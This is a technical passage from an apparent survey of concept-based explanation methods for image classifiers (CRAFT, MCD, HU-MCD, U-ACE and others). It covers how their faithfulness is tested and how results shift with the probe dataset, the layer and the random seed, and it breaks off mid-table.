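The second addition is a different measure of importance. TCAV relies on gradients, which Fel and colleagues consider noisy, especially far from the output. They instead multiply each concept's amount in *U* by its own random number between 0 and 1, rebuild the activation, and record the class score. After many repetitions, a concept's importance is its total Sobol index:

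importance = (average variance of the score when only this concept varies) / (variance of the score when all concepts vary)

The average runs over the possible settings of the other concepts. For the legs crop, the score is 3*m*₁ − 2*m*₂, where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the random multipliers for stripes and grass. The variances of the two terms are in the ratio 9 to 4, so the index is 9/13 (0.69) for stripes and 4/13 (0.31) for grass. If the score depended on the product of the two amounts, the index would be 4/7 for each, because the index counts their interaction toward both concepts.

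The Sobol index doesn't show whether a concept raises or lowers a class score, so an analyst needs another measure to find that out. In this example, grass lowers the zebra score, but its index would still be 0.31 if grass raised it. In deletion tests, ranking concepts by Sobol index matched the network's behaviour better than ranking them by TCAV score.

CRAFT can also show where a concept appears in a new photograph. It keeps *W* fixed, finds the non-negative amounts of each concept that best reproduce the photograph's activation, and traces those amounts back to the pixels. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the factorization may not be unique, as in the two-crop case above, but their results varied little between runs.

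### Concepts with more than one dimension

ACE, ICE and CRAFT all represent a concept as a single direction. Vielhaben and colleagues argue that this is too narrow. Fur, for example, might vary from light to dark and from smooth to curly. If these differences lie along separate directions, the activations for fur fill a plane, and a method limited to single directions can describe only part of it or must split it into several concepts. Their method, Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD), represents each concept as a subspace, which can be a line, a plane or something with more dimensions.

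MCD starts from the activations at the grid positions of the last hidden layer. It writes each one as a combination of as few of the others as possible. Activations that help to reproduce one another probably share a subspace, so MCD groups them, and PCA then finds a set of directions that spans each group. Whatever part of the activation space no concept covers becomes a remainder. An activation *z* then splits in exactly one way:

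*z* = *z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₖ + *z*ᵣ

Here *z*₁ to *z*ₖ are the parts that belong to the *k* concepts, and *z*ᵣ is the remainder. The class score at this layer is a weighted sum plus a constant, so applying the weights to each part and to the remainder gives contributions that add up exactly to the score minus the constant.

The same split provides a completeness score, the share of the weight vector's squared length that lies within the concepts' combined space. The analyst sets a target and adds concepts until the score reaches it. Across ten classes with a target of 0.5, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts per class, while a version using PCA directions needed 146.7.

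That comparison makes MCD look better than it is. Its concepts had 44.2 dimensions on average, so five of them use over 200 dimensions, more than the PCA version did. The list of concepts is shorter, but each one is much harder to describe. Vielhaben and colleagues also label the PCA version "ICE", although Zhang and colleagues recommended non-negative factorization, so the result is weak evidence about ICE as its designers would use it. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) also reports that MCD takes a lot of computation, and runs it on at most 10,000 activations per class.

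Grobrügge and colleagues found that MCD's concepts for a class often look too much alike for people to tell apart. Their 2025 successor to MCD, HU-MCD (human-understandable MCD), returns to segments but gets them from the Segment Anything Model, a network trained on human-annotated outlines. HU-MCD passes a mask through the classifier along with the image, rather than painting the surroundings grey, so that most layers process only the segment. The first layer also processes a narrow band around it, because hiding that band would blur the shape of small objects. HU-MCD sets the number of clusters to the average number of segments per photograph and then follows MCD's procedure.

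In one user study, 41 people matched a highlighted region to one of five concepts from the same class. They were right 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD. Guessing one concept at random would give 20%, though participants could select up to three or none. HU-MCD also did better than both in deletion tests, and at least as well as MCD in tests that added concepts to a blank image.

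The study covered only ten classes, and its result may arise because people can recognise regions whose boundaries follow human annotations, whether or not the classifier divides images the same way. Vielhaben and colleagues' objection to ACE's segments applies here too, although HU-MCD's segments are better. HU-MCD did find at least one suspicious association, with human hands appearing among the concepts for "tailed frog".

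### Singular vectors and faulty training images

Singular value decomposition, an older way to break up a table of numbers, finds the direction that accounts for the largest share of the summed squared activations, then the best direction at right angles to the first, and so on. *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition* (Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) applies it to the activations of whole photographs, so the method needs neither segments nor crops.

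A direction with a lot of variation may have no effect on the output, so Graziani and colleagues rank the directions again for each class. For each photograph, they multiply the amount of a direction by the sensitivity of the class score to it. To get the rank score, they average these products over the class, subtract the average for the other classes, and divide by the standard deviation for those other classes.

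Requiring the directions to be at right angles is a weakness, because concepts need not be. For the four zebra crops, the first singular vector is the mixture of stripes and grass from the factorization with *r* = 1. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar mixture in real photographs, where a direction for "police van" responded to both vehicle parts and dog paws. The paper's fuller version of the method clusters the photographs that score highest on a direction and uses the average activation of each cluster as a new concept direction. This separated the police logo from the dog fur, and the new directions need not be at right angles.

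The shorter paper also uses the directions to search for faulty training images, flagging those whose amounts of the discovered concepts fall far outside the usual range. In a 1% sample of the training images from ImageNet, a large public photograph collection, the flagged images included a drawing, a very blurred picture, and a scene with both a shovel and a lawn mower, either of which would have been a correct label. Another looked like a cliff but was a close-up of two ants on wood.

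The method narrows the search only a little. It flagged 23% of the sample, and the network classified 90% of the flagged images correctly, compared with 93% of the rest and 92% of images flagged with a random direction. On 1,000 new photographs, the network classified 73% of the flagged images and 78% of the others correctly, but only about 220 were flagged, so the gap could easily be chance. Accuracy is also an indirect measure, since a photograph can be hard to classify and still have the right label. The flags are more useful for deciding which images to inspect first than for removing images automatically.

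### What the user still has to decide

All these methods spare the user from collecting concept images, but none of them finds the number of concepts without some human choice.

| Method | What it analyses | What sets the number of concepts | Other main choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Segments | A chosen number of clusters, less those discarded | Segment sizes, layer, discard rules |
| ICE | Grid positions | A chosen number, which the loss in predictions can guide | Photographs |
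| CRAFT | Random crops | A chosen number for each factorization (25 in the original tests) | First layer, which concepts to split |
| MCD | Grid positions | A completeness target | Photographs |
| HU-MCD | Segments from a second network | The average number of segments per photograph | Smallest segment to keep |
| Singular vectors | Whole photographs | A chosen number of top-ranked directions | Layer, how finely to split directions |

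Users of the same method can choose very different settings. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, uses 10 clusters at a middle layer by default, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues used 25 at a later layer. MCD replaces the number of clusters with a completeness target, but the effect of that target depends on the network. Vielhaben and colleagues applied MCD to two networks with the same architecture but different training. Five concepts for "beach wagon" gave a completeness of 0.89 in the first network and 0.49 in the second. Across ten classes, 30 concepts in the second network gave lower completeness than three in the first. A target of 0.5 would therefore produce a very short list of concepts for the first network and a long one for the second.

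People name the concepts in every case, usually by looking at the images that express a concept most strongly and describing what they share. Fel and colleagues admit that some concepts are hard to label and that labelling can bring back the viewer's own expectations, which automatic discovery was meant to avoid. In the astronaut case, much of the explanation depends on the name "ski pants". Labelling the same crops "baggy trousers" would make the explanation less surprising, although the direction would be the same.

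Fel and colleagues suggest that image-captioning models could help name the concepts. A method can also favour concepts that people will recognise, as HU-MCD does with its segments. Vielhaben and colleagues deliberately left this out of MCD because it could make a network look more interpretable than it is.

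## Testing whether concept explanations match the model

CRAFT's explanation of the astronaut photograph is correct only if the network used the directions that Fel and colleagues named "dirt" and "ski pants". An explanation is faithful when it matches what the network uses to reach its output. An analyst could check this directly only by already knowing what the network uses, and would then not need the explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications on measures for evaluating explanations and sorts the measures into 41 groups. It lists the lack of known correct explanations to compare against as one reason evaluation is hard.

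Inspecting an explanation is not enough to tell whether it matches the model. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a person who sees an unexpected explanation cannot tell whether the method has failed or the network has learned something odd. If ACE had reported asphalt as important for police vans, either could have been true. An expected explanation is also weak evidence, because a method could report tyres while the network relied on asphalt.

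Researchers can get around the problem by building a test whose answer they already know, by removing or inserting concepts and observing how the output changes, or by measuring how much of the output the concepts jointly account for.

### Captions with a known amount of noise

Kim and colleagues designed their captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers as a test with a known answer. They trained four networks, each with a different level of noise in the captions. At a noise level of 0.3, each picture had a 30% chance of having a random word, such as "rabbit", as its caption instead of the right one.

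Kim and colleagues concluded that a network had relied on the picture if it stayed accurate on images without captions, and on the caption if its accuracy fell. They then computed TCAV scores for both concepts. They derived the picture CAVs from ordinary images of the class, and the caption CAVs from captioned images with all the pixels outside the caption shuffled.

For cabs, the accuracy test indicated that all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, including the network whose training captions were never wrong. The TCAV score for the picture was high for all four. For cucumbers, reliance varied between networks. Both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture rose with the noise level in the training captions.

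Participants saw saliency maps for only two networks, one trained with no noise and one trained with entirely random captions. For cabs, both networks relied on the picture, but participants judged the caption more important in the first network and saw no clear difference in the second. Whenever one of the two kinds of map led participants to the right answer, the other did not.

The reference answer in this experiment comes from removing the captions, which shows whether a network can classify images without them but not whether it used them when they were present. A network that used captions when available and the object otherwise would stay accurate without captions, and so would appear to rely on the object. Kim and colleagues therefore call their reference answer an approximation. Captions are also easy to isolate as a concept because they look nothing like a cab and appear in a known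 place, so success in this experiment is weaker evidence about concepts that overlap, such as stripes and fur.

### Synthetic images with known rules

Later researchers built whole datasets from invented concepts. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) generated images containing up to 15 shapes in random colours, only five of which affected the labels. They used several discovery methods to find five concepts each, then showed the ten image patches closest to each concept to only eight people per method. From these patches, people identified an average of 3.0 of the five relevant shapes with a version of ACE, 3.75 with *k*-means, 3.9 with PCA, and all five with Yeh and colleagues' own method. Their method looks for concepts that reproduce the network's predictions, whereas *k*-means groups whatever produces similar activations,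 even if it doesn't affect the predictions.

*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) uses a more elaborate design, with three classes and 16 artificial patterns that have invented names such as "Zorf". Two logical rules define each class, and each rule mentions eight patterns, some of which must be absent. Four patterns appear in the images but in none of the rules, so an explanation that mentions one of them does not match the rules. For concept bottleneck models, *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) provides a generator that lets researchers vary the concepts, the type of data and the quality of the concept labels to find out whether a failure comes from the model's design or its data.

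In all these datasets, the researchers know the rule that produced the labels, but a trained network may have learned a different one. If two patterns nearly always appeared together, for example, a network could rely on either. An explanation that correctly named the pattern it used could get a lower score for disagreeing with the rule. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that the answers from synthetic data are trustworthy only when researchers also build the model by hand, so that they know how it works. But a handmade model may have little in common with the networks people want explained.

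*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) raises the same objection to reference answers that ignore the model. It favours obtaining the reference answer by intervening and observing how the model responds, an approach tried on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images. This ties the answer to the trained network but also makes it depend on the intervention.

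### Removing and inserting concepts

Interventions also work on real photographs. Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE on 1,000 new photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They cut each photograph into segments and assigned every segment to the most similar concept. They then defined two sets:

- The smallest sufficient concepts are the smallest set that is enough for the network to predict the class.
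- The smallest destroying concepts are the smallest set whose removal makes the prediction wrong.

Adding the five most important concepts restored about 80% of the original accuracy. Removing them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had originally classified correctly. Ghorbani and colleagues also plotted the results for random and reversed orders, an essential comparison because deleting any large part of a photograph reduces accuracy somewhat.

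They also pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 classes, including zebras, the network recognised more than 80% of these collages, although they contained no whole animal or object. For more than half of the classes, it recognised over 40%. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time.

Other tests remove concepts from the activations. In the earlier zebra example, the crop of legs in grass had the activation (2, 2, 3) and a zebra score of 1. Setting its amount of "stripes" to zero changes the activation to (0, 2, 2) and the score to −2. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of edit to compute two scores. Concept deletion removes the concepts one by one, starting with the most important, and measures the area above the accuracy curve. Concept insertion adds the concepts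 back to a blank activation and measures how fast accuracy recovers. Suppose accuracy starts at 100% and falls to 40%, 20% and 10% after three deletions under one ranking, and to 90%, 60% and 10% under another. The average loss is 77 percentage points for the first and 47 for the second, so the first ranking gets the better deletion score.

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* raises two objections to deletion tests. First, it is unclear how to delete a concept, because painting over it in grey or setting activations to zero may leave traces of it or damage other concepts. Second, the edited input may be unlike anything in the training data, and networks can behave unpredictably on such inputs. If a network misclassifies a photograph full of grey holes, the cause may be the holes rather than the missing concept. Editing activations has the same problem, because there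 may be no real photograph that produces the edited activations. Researchers have also exploited this problem by modifying a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its reliance on undesirable features.

Comparing an importance ranking with a random one removes part of this problem, because both involve the same kind of edit. But deleting concepts that cover more of the photograph leaves larger holes, so ranking concepts by size alone could look fairly faithful. A better control would delete random regions of the same total area.

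Deletion can also test a bottleneck model's concepts. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers masked the part of an image that showed a concept. The models still output values for concepts that were completely hidden. A model might infer the colour of a hidden wing from the rest of the bird, perhaps correctly, but a user would probably assume the value describes what the image shows.

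### How much of the output the concepts account for

A concept can pass a deletion test even if the full list of concepts explains little of the network's behaviour. Yeh and colleagues therefore proposed a completeness score for the whole set:

completeness = (*A*ᶜ − *A*ʳ) / (*A*ⁿ − *A*ʳ)

*A*ⁿ is the network's accuracy, *A*ʳ is the accuracy of random guessing, and *A*ᶜ is the best accuracy obtainable from the concept scores alone. These scores measure how closely each part of an input matches each concept. To estimate *A*ᶜ, Yeh and colleagues train a small second network to turn the scores back into an activation, which they pass through the original network's remaining layers. If the original network is right 90% of the time, random guessing is right 10% of the time, and the network using only concept scores is right 82% of the time, completeness is (82 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.9. In one of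 their tests, on film reviews, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97.

Completeness can detect concepts that matter only in combination. Suppose an input belongs to a class when it contains exactly one of two concepts, *a* and *b*, and the class score is *a* + *b* − 2*ab*. If each concept is present half the time, knowing only one of them predicts the class no better than guessing, so each concept alone has a completeness of 0, while the pair has a completeness of 1. The sensitivity to *a* is 1 − 2*b*, which is positive for class members that contain *a* and negative for those that contain *b*. TCAV would therefore score *a* at 0.5, which looks like no effect. Yeh and colleagues' importance measure, ConceptSHAP, averages how much a concept adds to completeness over all the orders in which the concepts could be added. It also gives *a* and *b* 0.5 each, but these values are equal shares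 of the pair's completeness of 1.

A high completeness score does not show that people can understand the concepts. An analyst could call every number in an activation a concept and get perfect completeness without explaining anything. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* that any set of concepts that reproduces the activations exactly is complete, whatever the concepts mean, and say that their meaning needs a separate evaluation. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) had pointed out in *Explaining Explanations* that a list of all of a network's operations and parameters would be a perfectly complete explanation, but few people could learn anything from it.

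The second network is another reason for caution, because it can perform much of the computation that turns concept scores into a prediction. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* proposes replacing the concepts with random ones and checking whether the faithfulness score falls. Both Yeh and colleagues' measure and ICE's comparison of rebuilt and original predictions failed this check. This can happen because, in a layer that outputs three numbers, three random directions will almost always preserve all the information, and a flexible enough second network can recover it. Neither measure uses the importance values shown to the user, so those values could be badly wrong without affecting the score.

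Completeness also compares predictions with the true labels, not with the network's own output. Two models that are each right 90% of the time could disagree on 20% of the inputs. Kůr and colleagues avoid this by measuring how well the concepts recover the original outputs. They prove a limit for methods that rebuild activations:

output error ≤ *L* × reconstruction error

*L* is the largest factor by which the later layers can amplify a change in the activation, so a close reconstruction guarantees similar outputs only if *L* is small enough. Bhusal and colleagues selected images that a network had classified correctly and rebuilt their activations from CRAFT's concepts. For the class "train", accuracy fell from 100% to 40%. Their own method, FACE, adds a penalty for changed predictions to the factorization and kept accuracy at 100%. Because the penalty trains FACE to preserve predictions,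 this result does not independently show that its concepts are the right ones.

Such large failures may not be typical. Kůr and colleagues tested five ways of building concepts on ResNet-50, an image classifier. The actual output errors were about a quarter of the limit just before the final layer and about a tenth at the previous stage. Most reconstruction errors lay in directions that had little effect on the output.

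### ConceptSMILE: five tests on retinal photographs

Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, combined several tests in one audit. They used 40 photographs of the retina, ten from each of four public datasets (HRF, APTOS, ODIR and IDRiD), and three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The concept scores came from MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that answered a fixed text prompt about each photograph.

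The audit divides a photograph into about seven regions and blacks out 50 different combinations of them. It records how much each concept score changes, then trains a third model to predict these changes from the list of hidden regions, giving more weight to edited photographs that remain similar to the original. Mollapour and colleagues report five measures:

- Attribution accuracy is how well the regions that the third model finds important match the concept's true location.
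- Fidelity is how well the third model predicts the changes in the concept score.
- Faithfulness is the correlation between how strongly an edit affects the concept's own regions and how much its score changes.
- Stability is how far the explanation stays the same after someone adds a date or a hospital logo to the photograph.
- Consistency is how little the importance scores vary when the analyst repeats the audit.

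No system did best on everything. Averaged over the experiments, the third model accounted for 85% of the variation in MedSAM's score changes and 51% in Qwen's. For blood vessels, however, Qwen had the higher faithfulness in all four datasets, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.71. The IDRiD results for blood vessels show how far the measures can diverge:

| Measure | MedSAM | Qwen2.5-VL | Better |
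|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity (*R*²) | 0.71 | 0.20 | MedSAM |
| Faithfulness (correlation) | 0.41 | 0.71 | Qwen |
| Stability with a date added (overlap) | 0.66 | 0.97 | Qwen |
| Stability with a logo added (overlap) | 0.43 | 0.99 | Qwen |
| Consistency (standard deviation, lower is better) | 0.003 | 0.012 | MedSAM |

These figures use one of the audit's two measures of similarity between photographs. With the other, Qwen is the more consistent system. The pattern also depends on the concept. With a date added, MedSAM's explanations for the optic disc were very stable, with overlaps of 0.96 to 0.98, while Qwen's overlaps ranged from 0.43 to 0.67.

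The table omits attribution accuracy because the published figures look unreliable. All six accuracy and F1 values for Qwen on HRF match the fidelity values listed for Qwen on APTOS to four decimal places, under the same similarity measure. This suggests a copying error.

The study had no diagnostic classifier, so it tested whether concept scores respond to the right parts of a photograph, but not whether a diagnosis depends on the concepts. Mollapour and colleagues say that their results do not prove causation, that black patches may not resemble plausible changes in a retina, and that no clinicians took part. With only about seven regions, a single patch can also hide far more than a small lesion. The researchers had hoped to include Gemini, a commercial model, but the many altered photographs appeared to trigger its provider's safety or usage restrictions. Auditing a commercial system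 this way may therefore require the provider's permission.

### Whether the measures agree

Different measures can give conflicting results even when they share a name. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) expresses eight definitions of faithfulness for feature-based explanations, such as saliency maps, in one mathematical form. One definition requires an explanation's numbers to predict the size of each change in the output, while another requires only that they rise and fall with the changes. An explanation that predicts changes of 1, 2 and 3 when the actual changes are 10, 20 and 30 scores poorly on the first and perfectly on the second.

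Concept-based methods have the same problem, and most arrived with a test of their own. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* compares these tests:

| Method | What the test does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | Paints a concept's pixels grey | Class accuracy |
| MCD | Replaces the pixels with a plausible fill | Class accuracy |
| HU-MCD | Masks the pixels as the network processes the image | Class accuracy |
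| CRAFT | Sets a concept's amount to zero | Class score |
| ICE | Rebuilds the activation from the concepts | Error in the class score, and agreement on the top class |
| ConceptSHAP | Rebuilds the activation with a second network | Accuracy relative to the original |

A good result on one of these tests therefore cannot be compared directly with a good result on another.

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* tries to solve this with a common benchmark based on a measure called Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF). SURF predicts the network's output with a simple linear formula that uses the amount of each concept and its stated importance, then measures the error across all classes. This is close to the calculation a person might make when reading the explanation. SURF was the only measure tested whose scores got worse as the explanations became more random. Several leading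 discovery methods that had done well on earlier tests were not faithful on this benchmark.

That is the best evidence so far that earlier tests were too lenient, but it comes from the paper that introduced the new measure and applies only to a network's final layer. A linear formula may also suit some methods better than others. CRAFT's Sobol index, for example, has no sign, so it could rank concepts correctly and still predict the output badly. A low SURF score shows that a user could not reconstruct the network's output from the explanation with a linear formula, but the network might still use those concepts.

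## How much results change with the dataset, the layer and the random seed

A faithfulness test covers one explanation, which an analyst produced with one probe dataset, at one layer, in one set of runs. A second analyst studying the same network could make different choices and reach a different answer. Researchers have measured these disagreements mainly for CAVs in image classifiers. Changing the probe dataset can replace most of an explanation. Changing the layer or the random images usually has a smaller effect, but it can still reverse a conclusion.

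### Where the concepts come from

Schwalbe lists 18 image datasets that researchers have used to define concepts in advance. Four, including ImageNet and Broden, are large and varied. Five show faces, two show traffic signs, one shows birds and one contains knee x-rays. The other five are simple sets of shapes, colours or materials. Thirteen datasets have labels for whole images ("this person has a beard") and seven have outlines of the pixels that show a concept, including two that have both.

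Even the broadest collections cover concepts unevenly. Broden has 63,305 images and labels for 584 kinds of object and 234 parts of objects, but only 47 textures and 11 colours, and some of its concepts have as few as ten examples. An analyst has plenty of material for testing whether a network uses wheels, but for clinical signs this inventory has only the knee x-rays, with ten labelled features. Testing a clinical sign would probably require collecting new labels or borrowing a dataset that fits the network poorly.

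### One network, two probe datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues measured the effect of changing the probe dataset. They explained the same network, a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, using two datasets from Broden separately, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). The leading concepts for "hockey arena" changed from grandstand and ice rink to plaything and road.

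They also trained CAVs for 32 concepts, once with each collection, at the last layer before the class scores. The classifiers worked well, with an average AUC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random image with the concept above a random image without it. Yet the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.087 in the paper's table (0.078 in its text). "Ceiling" had the highest similarity, at 0.27, and "plate", "rock" and "sofa" were slightly below zero. Two random directions in the layer's 512-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so many of the pairs were hardly more alike than random directions.

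Two CAVs for the same concept can both classify well and still point in different directions. Suppose a layer outputs three numbers that measure dogs, grass and furniture. In one collection every dog stands on a lawn, and the dog images have the activation (1, 4, 0). In the other every dog lies on a sofa, and the dog images have the activation (1, 0, 4). Images without dogs have the activation (0, 0, 0) in both. Subtracting the mean activation of the images without dogs from that of the dog images gives the CAVs (1, 4, 0) and (1, 0, 4). Each separates its own collection perfectly, but their cosine similarity is only 1/17, or about 0.06.

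Now suppose the "bedroom" score is the third number minus the second, so dogs have no effect on it. A step along the lawn direction lowers the score, and a step along the sofa direction raises it. The TCAV score of "dog" for "bedroom" is therefore 0 with the first collection and 1 with the second, and both values wrongly indicate that dogs affect the "bedroom" score.

The real datasets differ in similar ways. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little of the room, while ADE20k's show whole bedrooms.

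Two CAVs can also have low similarity without either having picked up the background. If two numbers in an activation track dogs equally well, one classifier may rely on the first and another on the second, and both will find dogs anywhere. Testing each CAV on the other collection would help tell these cases apart, since the lawn classifier in the example would miss every dog on a sofa, but Ramaswamy and colleagues report accuracy only within each collection. They also give no similarity for CAVs trained on two halves of the same collection, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the change of dataset rather than from ordinary sampling.

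They advise choosing probe images that resemble the network's training data, and they propose a way to measure the resemblance. They replaced the scene network's final layer with a new one, trained only on the probe images to reproduce the network's original predictions. The new layer matched 75.7% of the predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. An explanation restricted to labelled concepts would probably do worse, because the new layer could use the full activations. The figure was 89.3% for a concept bottleneck model trained on the CUB bird images and probed with images from the same dataset.

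### Names for single neurons

Network Dissection, introduced by David Bau and colleagues in 2017, names individual neurons instead of directions. A neuron here means one of the stacked grids in a convolutional layer's output. The method finds the image regions where the neuron responds most strongly and compares them with the regions people have outlined for each concept. Each concept's score is the area the two sets of regions share divided by the total area they cover. The method names the neuron after the highest-scoring concept if its score is above 0.04.

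Ramaswamy and colleagues named 123 neurons of the scene network with both ADE20k and Pascal. Some names changed only in wording, such as "plant" and "potted plant", but 69 neurons got very different names according to the paper's full list (60 according to the main text). For example, neuron 239 was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

One possible reason is that a neuron responds to several things and each dataset reveals a different one. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this and found that only seven of the 69 neurons passed the 0.04 threshold for both names. That count may be too low, because the datasets use different vocabularies. ADE20k's labels include "autobus" and "plane" where Pascal's have "bus" and "airplane". Nine of the 69 neurons changed to "bus" with Pascal, and all nine have a bus score of exactly zero with ADE20k, as expected if ADE20k had no label called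 "bus".

Many of the names were also weakly supported. Neuron 257 was named "tent" with ADE20k, where its score of 0.042 was barely over the threshold, and "bus" with Pascal, where its score was 0.279. The scores suggest that "bus" has much more support, but a reader given only the two names would see a contradiction.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

If a network recognises bathrooms by first recognising toilets, then toilets should be at least as easy to recognise as bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by training linear classifiers for the concepts in Broden and CUB, the two most common probe datasets. They compared concepts with classes by normalised average precision, which allows for some labels being much rarer than others. In Broden, the median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes they are used to explain. In CUB, a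 dataset of birds, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

The pattern also held within single explanations. For each of ten randomly chosen scene classes, at least one of the five most important concepts was harder to learn than the class itself. The concepts were ranked by a method that writes a class as a weighted sum of concepts. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its concepts ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door".

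Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn, and recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This seems too strict, because several unreliable clues can combine into a more reliable answer. If five independent clues are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 84% of the time. A network could therefore recognise a class from five concepts that are each harder to detect than the class itself. The comparison also favours the classes, because the network was trained to recognise scenes, not concepts. Still, a concept that scores 9.6% gives the analyst little reason to believe that the CAV represents a screen door, whether or not the network uses it.

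### Estimates that allow for uncertainty

A concept that is rare in the probe dataset, or that the network barely represents, still gets an importance score, and that score looks as reliable as any other. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) proposes U-ACE, which estimates the error in each concept and reduces its importance score accordingly.

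U-ACE gets its concept scores from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, so the analyst types "wing" instead of collecting pictures of wings. It then checks how well the activations of the network under study can reproduce CLIP's scores for that word. A poor match means a large error. Finally, it fits the class score as a weighted sum of the concept scores, with a penalty on weights for uncertain concepts. In a simplified case, the result is:

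importance = *a* / (1 + *λσ*²)

Here *a* is the importance that an error-free concept would get, *σ*² is the variance of the error in the concept's direction, and *λ* sets the strength of the correction. If *λσ*² is 4, the importance shrinks to a fifth of *a*. An ordinary fit lacks this correction, so when the list contains many irrelevant concepts, one of them is likely to rank first by chance. Piratla and colleagues tested U-ACE on pictures of cars and planes by adding 50 animal names to the list. U-ACE kept the relevant concepts near the top of the ranking, while two other CLIP-based methods got steadily worse.

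They also repeated the comparison of ADE20k and Pascal, with 50 scene classes and 730 concepts, and measured how far each important concept moved in the ranking as a share of the list's length:

| Method | Average move between ADE20k and Pascal |
|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.41 |
| Explanation fitted to people's concept labels | 0.41 |
| Two methods that use CLIP without allowing for uncertainty | 0.32 and 0.33 |
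| U-ACE | 0.19 |

In the second row, explanations based on human labels changed as much as TCAV's, even though human labels are about as good as concept detection gets. Much of the change must therefore come from differences between the datasets in what appears together, and better CAVs would not remove those differences. Part of U-ACE's improvement seems to come from CLIP and the rest from the correction.

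U-ACE gains some of its stability by giving concepts that are rare or missing in the probe dataset an importance near zero. A reader could take that as evidence that the network ignores the concept, when the dataset has too few examples to show whether it does. Reporting the estimate and its error separately would avoid this misreading. Piratla and colleagues also note that CLIP may not have learned the concepts of a specialised field.

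### Different layers, different answers

A CAV belongs to one layer, while analysts usually want to know about the whole network. *Explaining Explainability* examines whether CAVs from two layers can mean the same thing. Let *f* be the part of the network that turns an earlier layer's activation *a*₁ into a later layer's activation *a*₂. The CAVs *v*₁ and *v*₂ are consistent if adding either one has the same effect on everything that follows:

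*f*(*a*₁ + *v*₁) = *a*₂ + *v*₂, for every input

Most convolutional networks replace negative numbers with zero, and that step alone can make exact consistency between layers impossible. If *f* does nothing else and *v*₁ adds 2 to a number, the output rises from 1 to 3 when the number is 1, rises from 0 to 1 when it is −1, and stays at 0 when it is −3. No single *v*₂ can match changes of 2, 1 and 0. The paper proves that exact consistency requires *f* to be linear, apart from a possible repeating part whose period matches *v*₁, which a trained network is unlikely to have. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, CAVs for "striped" in neighbouring layers were more consistent than random directions, but even vectors optimised for consistency did not achieve it.

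TCAV scores can disagree between layers of the same network. The researchers tested this with Elements, a generator they built for synthetic images that each contain four objects of varying colour, shape, texture, size and position. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles", and there are enough of them that a network has to use the right concepts to be accurate. In a network with 99.98% accuracy, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although linear classifiers could recognise shapes in both layers with over 93% accuracy.

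Such reversals are a minority. The researchers gave each pair of concept and class a consistency score, which is 1 if every layer puts the TCAV score on the same side of the average for random CAVs and 0 if the layers split evenly. The mean was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for the ResNet-50 (16 concepts and six ImageNet classes). The layers split evenly in 5.5% of cases for Elements and 2.1% for the ResNet-50. But 23% and 14% of cases scored 0.5 or less, so at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. The researchers recommend testing several layers.

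### The case for the penultimate layer

*E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) recommends using the penultimate layer whenever the analyst is interested in the last few layers. The gradient there is usually the same weights *w* for every photograph, so a single dot product with the CAV, *w* · *v*, replaces a separate calculation for each. This also means that a single CAV can only score 0 or 1, which is why *Explaining Explainability* leaves such layers out.

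The shortcut depends on earlier layers giving similar scores. Aslam and colleagues measured this as 1 minus the average difference between the TCAV scores of the two layers. They tested three image networks and one language model on five datasets, with 28 concepts and 30 CAVs per concept. Most of the agreement scores were above 0.75 up to four layers back when they computed CAVs as a difference of means. A few of their results for image networks show how much the pattern varies:

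| Network, data and type of CAV | Nearest layer | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
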